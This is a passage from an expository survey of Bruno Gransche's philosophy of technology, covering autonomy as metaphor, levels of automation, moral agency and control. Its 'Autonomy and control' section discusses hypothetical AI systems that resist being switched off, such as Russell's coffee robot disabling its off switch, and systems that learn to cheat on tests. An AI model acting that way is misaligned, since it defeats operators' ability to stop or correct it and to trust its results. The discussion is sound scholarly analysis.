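Bellon and colleagues refuse to give engineers the precise instructions they usually need, such as how fast a robot should approach a person or how it should greet someone at a formal event. They argue that even between people, such instructions do not follow from general rules, and that a universal set of rules for artificial assistants "does not make sense". They also distinguish following a rule from finding one's way among alternative rules. Anna's speaker could easily follow the rule "never read messages aloud when guests are present", but it would also have to recognise when to break it, for example when a guest's child is missing and the message gives her location.

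Their answer is to use the model as a "heuristic checklist". A designer decides which factors are relevant to a particular product, then considers what the device would have to detect. This is useful at the start of a project, when changes are easy to make. But the checklist is so broad that it can fit almost any outcome. If the speaker offended guests, the designer could always find a factor to explain it afterwards, but the model would not have predicted which one.

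The book also answers only part of the project's question. Bellon and colleagues discuss at length how a machine might take account of what is fitting, but they leave open when designers should build this ability into a system and when they should avoid it, saying only that the question is urgent. It matters in the dinner party example because a speaker with more information about Anna's guests, health and friendships can be more tactful, but has to monitor everyone in the room more closely to get it. Some households may be better off with a clumsy speaker that collects none of this information.

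Language models have since eased the problem of rules. A developer can now describe Anna's dinner to a model in ordinary words and get a sensible suggestion, though nobody has written a rule for the case. The developer still has to decide what information the device may collect and how to check its behaviour. The five factors could help test it. A tester could keep the message the same, replace the manager with an old friend or the dinner with breakfast, and see whether the speaker's behaviour changes when it should.

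It is unclear whether anyone has tested FASA or whether developers outside the project have used it. In late 2025 PhilArchive counted one citation of the *Interaction Studies* article. The book applies the model to existing cases, including the barista and Clippy, the animated paper clip that interrupted Microsoft Office users with advice. This shows that the factors can describe known failures. A better test would be to have two groups of designers develop the same assistant, give only one group the checklist, and then ask users which result behaved more appropriately.

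## Autonomy and intelligence as metaphors: the writing on AI since 2024

The 2009 ministry report had already said that people lack proper words for machines that take over human functions. Since 2024 this has been Gransche's main subject. In *Normgiving Technology?*, published in the Croatian journal *Synthesis Philosophica* and listed on PhilArchive as "Normirajuća tehnika?", Gransche (2024) argues that calling a robot autonomous is a metaphor, and that people draw false conclusions when they forget this. The issue's editors, Wiegerling and Radinković (2024), in *Technikphilosophie im Zeitalter „autonomer Technik“*, also doubt that anyone can apply the concept of autonomy consistently to technical systems, but they accept that engineers and philosophers now use it this way.

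### Self-given law

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law". Gransche follows Immanuel Kant, for whom a person is autonomous when she is both the author of a law and subject to it. She does not have to have invented the law. She may learn from her parents never to lie, but she makes the rule her own by recognising it as binding when she could have rejected it. The opposite is heteronomy, living by laws that others set. In Gransche's view, machines are always heteronomous because people construct them and specify their purpose.

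Gransche writes that a car with autonomy in the full sense could announce that it did not want to go to Munich today and would rather rev its engine, because that vibrates so nicely. Nobody would have any use for such a car, since people who want an autonomous car want one that takes them to Munich without their help.

Gransche's test of autonomy is whether an agent can make an exception of itself. He adapts a line about sovereignty from the jurist Carl Schmitt: "Autonomous is he who decides on the exception." A person can accept that a rule applies to everyone, including her, and still break it just this once. Gransche holds that no robot could make this judgement. He argues that even people who follow rules like robots differ from robots, because they could stop following them.

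This test fits badly with Kant, who thought that people who make an exception for themselves are giving in to inclination, which is a form of heteronomy. Gransche can reply that only the ability to make exceptions matters, but then he needs an argument that people have this ability in a sense that machines lack. He grants that biology and upbringing influence people, but argues that these influences do not determine what people choose, since they often conflict. Conflicting influences are not enough to show freedom, however. A chess program also weighs conflicting considerations, such as attacking and protecting its king, and nobody concludes that it is free. Gransche adds that readers who reject Kant's strong view of freedom can still use it as a contrast to what engineers mean by autonomy.

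### Automation and the levels of technical autonomy

Gransche also distinguishes "autonomous" in the engineers' sense from "automatic". An automatic system runs processes set by its designers and switches between them by fixed rules when its sensors detect a change. Anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system selects its own means and strategy for reaching a goal that people set. It may also change some of its rules by learning, but Gransche points out that the rules it follows for learning come from outside.

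Engineers often distinguish autonomous systems by their ability to decide. One paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory even credits them with "free will". Gransche objects that this explains one unclear word with another. Someone running for a train could sit down or hold his breath instead, but he does not consider these options, because he wants to catch the train. Deciding therefore depends on wanting something. Gransche argues that machines want nothing, so they can only sort given options by given criteria.

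Researchers have tried to organize the subject with scales. The best-known, published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, has ten levels. At the first, a person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At the second, the computer helps work out the options. At the tenth, the computer does the whole job if it "decides" the job should be done, and informs the person only if it "decides" to. Sheridan and Verplank called these levels of automation, but later writers have cited them as levels of autonomy.

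Later scales divide up the task. Mica Endsley and David Kaber looked separately at monitoring a situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, since a machine may do one of these alone and need a person for the next. ALFUS, a framework for unmanned vehicles, also takes into account how complex the mission is, how difficult the environment is and how much human help the vehicle needs. A drone that can search a burning building by itself would therefore rank above one that can only cross an empty field.

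Gransche prefers the three levels from the 2014 report he wrote with Hubig and others. On a drive to Munich, they might look like this:

| Level | What there is to choose | On the drive | Can people delegate it to a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | goals, and which rules to recognise | whether to go at all, and whether speed may come before safety | no |
| Strategic | a way to reach the goal | which route to take | yes |
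| Operational | the means along the way | how hard to brake | yes |

An autopilot that follows a set route has only operational autonomy, while one that picks the route also has strategic autonomy. Gransche thinks only the normative level is autonomy in the literal sense. He and his co-authors knew the word might mislead, but they kept it for the other two levels so that engineers could relate the model to their own work. The model therefore still contains the metaphor it was designed to expose. The other scales contain it too, because a machine at the top of any of them still has not chosen its task.

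The line between the normative and strategic levels is less clear in practice than in the model. If a passenger asks for the best route, the car has to weigh minutes saved against the danger to children outside a school. Somebody sets that trade-off in a conventional program, but a system that has learned from examples of human driving may apply one that nobody chose or even knows about. The car has still not given itself a law, but it is doing part of what Gransche reserves for people.

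### Two words and their histories

Gransche takes his account of metaphor mainly from Ricœur. The statement "nature is a temple" is literally false, but nature is like a temple in some ways, and the metaphor presents it as one. Metaphors therefore need difference as well as likeness, and people misunderstand them when they forget the difference. The philosopher Donald Davidson remarked that likeness is trivial because everything is like everything else in endless ways. Gransche answers that a speaker's choice of likeness, and the reason for it, are not trivial.

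Gransche traces "autonomy" through three stages. The Greeks applied it to states that made their own laws, free from foreign rule and from tyrants. Kant extended it to persons. A person has no citizens to govern, but she gives herself laws as a state does and obeys them as a citizen does. Engineers then extended it to machines. A robot vacuum cleaner works without anyone steering it, much as a free person acts without orders, but it has no will of its own.

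Gransche (2024) writes in *Rethinking AI with Transformative Philosophy* that "intelligence" has a similar history. He derives the word from a Latin expression for sorting things by hand, such as lentils from stones. People then applied it to thinking, and later to software. The sorting sense is partly a reconstruction from the word's parts, since Roman authors already used the verb to mean "understand".

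These histories create a difficulty for Gransche. If human autonomy is itself a metaphor taken from politics, it is hard to see why Kant was entitled to apply the word to something new and engineers are not. Gransche concedes this and says he does not want to correct a wrong use with a right one, because someone could correct Kant in turn by citing Herodotus. The errors therefore lie in what people infer from the term "autonomous robot", not in the term itself.

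In a chapter of *Künstliche Intelligenz, Mensch und Gesellschaft*, edited by Heinlein and Huchler (2024), Gransche and the ethicist Arne Manzeschke suggest checking such inferences by writing the metaphor out in full, as "B is like A in respect H, but without x and with y". For AI, this might read "these IT systems are like naturally intelligent beings in solving problems, but without emotions and with a perfect memory". The formula is useful because it commits speakers to specific claims that others can check. For example, "a perfect memory" describes a database fairly well but not a language model, which often gets facts wrong. Gransche and Manzeschke admit that the formula works only if people know enough about both things being compared. Since neither human intelligence nor AI has a settled definition, people can transfer almost any trait from one to the other.

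### What people get wrong

Gransche expects people who miss the metaphor to credit software with consciousness, emotions or free will, and then to demand rights for it. He mentions Saudi Arabia, which gave citizenship to a robot in 2017, and jokes about robots marrying for love or going on strike. In his view, nobody can grant rights to a machine, because it cannot recognise or reject them. To hold rights, it would also need a say in making the laws, as other members of a legal community have.

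The argument would also rule out rights for newborn babies, who can neither recognise a right nor vote. Many legal systems protect animals because they can suffer, without requiring that they give themselves laws. Gransche is right that calling a machine "intelligent" is no evidence that it is conscious, but his account of autonomy does not settle whether a machine could have experiences that matter morally.

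His point about responsibility is better. If a bank says its system "decided" to refuse a loan, the customer may not think to ask who chose the criteria. Gransche writes that such systems treat people according to laws "which are not our laws", and that calling the systems autonomous hides who made those laws. He considers this a deliberate way to deflect responsibility. He offers little evidence of intent, but the wording obscures the bank's role from the customer whether or not the bank means it to.

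Gransche also thinks the metaphor changes how people see themselves, which worries him more than the humanising of machines. People who constantly hear of autonomous robots may come to think of their own autonomy as following rules and optimising processes. In the chapter in Heinlein and Huchler, he and Manzeschke suggest that machines could become literally intelligent without improving, if people narrowed the word "intelligent" to what machines can already do. They cite a 2021 workshop in Karlsruhe where Chinese participants said that the Chinese word for intelligence now appears only in the term for AI. But the participants also said that Chinese speakers use other words for human intelligence, so the idea may have survived under different words. Gransche's article cites no study of whether such language has changed how people understand their own choices.

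### The Transformative Philosophy programme

Gransche has turned these ideas into a training programme for managers called Transformative Philosophy, which grew out of LeDiLe, his ministry-funded project at KIT. His partners were VINCI Energies, an international infrastructure company, and the industry association VDE. Past, present and future presidents of the Society for Philosophy and Technology also helped develop the programme. The 2024 paper on it gives his title as "PD Dr.", which indicates he had completed a habilitation by then.

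The programme is for decision-makers in technology companies and associations, from middle managers to chief executives. Gransche argues that society cannot wait for universities to reform engineering degrees, because the people shaping digital technology are already at work. University courses of 30 hours a semester exist, but few managers have time for them. He therefore offers shorter formats:

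- a talk with discussion, in person and online, that needs no preparation
- a series of three events, in which participants hear a provocation, try it out in their daily work and compare what they noticed, and then discuss it in a half-day workshop
- a "Thinkathon", a closed meeting of two and a half days for harder subjects

In one module, participants look at AI as if in an atlas, using the researcher Kate Crawford's map of everything needed for a single response from Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. The map includes rare earths, the energy that data centres use and the dumps where old equipment ends up. It also includes people, such as miners in Congo, workers on electronic waste dumps in India, online pieceworkers in Pakistan, and users who train AI systems by solving the puzzles that prove they are human. Crawford's slogan is that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". Gransche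 amends this to "neither merely artificial nor inherently intelligent", which is more accurate because a processor is artificial even if the metals in it were mined.

Gransche also wants to unsettle participants' habits of thought, for example by showing them that bridges can be racist. He presumably means a case that the political theorist Langdon Winner made famous in 1980. Winner wrote that the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black people who relied on buses to reach the beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges replied in 1999 that the parkways were closed to buses anyway and that other roads led to the beach. The historian Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges on one of these parkways and found them lower than those on comparable roads, which gives Winner some support. Moses's motive remains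 in dispute, so the example is more useful as an exercise in weighing evidence than as an established fact.

According to the paper, the project tested formats and a series of modules, but the paper reports no measured outcomes. It does not give the number of participants or report whether any of them later designed or bought something different. In the article on autonomy, Gransche wants the public, rather than "tech giant CEOs", to decide how far technical ideas should reshape the meaning of autonomy. The programme is in some tension with this aim, because training executives may make them more thoughtful but gives the public no more say.

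### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made the best-known case against views like Gransche's in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argued that an agent can be a source of moral good or evil without having a mind. They used "autonomy" to mean only that an agent can change its own state without a direct prompt from outside. They also separated accountability from responsibility. If a hospital's scheduling program repeatedly sends urgent patients to the back of the queue, the program is accountable in their sense because it is the source of the harm. People can modify, disconnect or delete it without having to believe that it feels guilty or deserves blame.

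Gransche rejects Floridi and Sanders's claim that goal-directed behaviour is enough for having goals, because an agent can pursue a goal that someone else has set. That is true but shows only that the scheduling program lacks autonomy in Kant's sense, which Floridi and Sanders did not claim for it. Their approach is attractive when many people each contributed a little to a system and none did anything clearly wrong, since investigators can still identify what caused the harm and stop it. But investigators can do this without calling the program a moral agent, so Gransche gives up little by refusing the term, which the hospital might welcome as an excuse. In his paper on the training programme, he notes that the rapid development of AI has led philosophers to take up the question again.

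### Autonomy and control

Operators also need to know whether a machine will do what they want, whatever it is called, and Gransche's distinction does not help them much. In the paper on the programme, he describes AI systems as taking steps to overcome resistance to the goals people have given them. An operator's attempt to stop such a system would also count as resistance to those goals.

He and Manzeschke come close to this problem in a 2025 conference volume, in the part introduced by Heuser (2025). They argue that words like "cooperation" imply a likeness that people share with dogs but not with AI. Dogs feel pain and hunger and want to live, which is why a dog may try to save a drowning person. They write that no AI system prefers, in an existential sense, to be switched on. But a system does not need to value its existence to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart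 Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which may disable its off switch because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

Such a robot would be heteronomous and still out of control. Gransche writes that machines follow someone else's laws, and he is right about where their goals come from, but they may still not do what that person intended. Developers choose the training data and the scoring, but nobody writes the rules that a system learns from them. A system rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. Gransche's 2015 book describes this situation better than his 2024 article does, because it is about people who start things without being able to foresee the results, though he does not make this connection in the article.

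Instead, he treats warnings about AI mainly as further cases of misread metaphor. One example is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause in large AI experiments. He has a point about its phrase "nonhuman minds", but the letter also warned of "loss of control of our civilization", and people can lose control of something that has no mind. In Heinlein and Huchler, he and Manzeschke link an earlier letter from 2015 to old stories of human arrogance, such as that of the Golem, a clay guardian that turned on the community it was meant to protect. They quote the letter's sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but people require the same of ordinary machines such as lifts. The likeness to a legend may help explain why such warnings attract attention, but it has no bearing on whether they are correct.

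A 2025 conference programme, *Conference Agenda*, lists Gransche among the chairs of a symposium on technology, metaphor and narrative. The abstracts for *New Directions in Philosophy of Technology*, a University of Bergen workshop probably held in June 2026, include his talk on what happens to the meaning of "I can" when technical systems increasingly do things for people. In it he proposed a theory of how knowing, wanting and acting depend on each other and how technology changes them together. The talk continues his concern with lost skills from his work on assistive systems.

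The abstract does not mention catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The 2024 article does not discuss alignment either. It sets aside whether machines might one day develop something like reason or will as speculation. It is unclear whether Gransche has addressed alignment in other talks or interviews.
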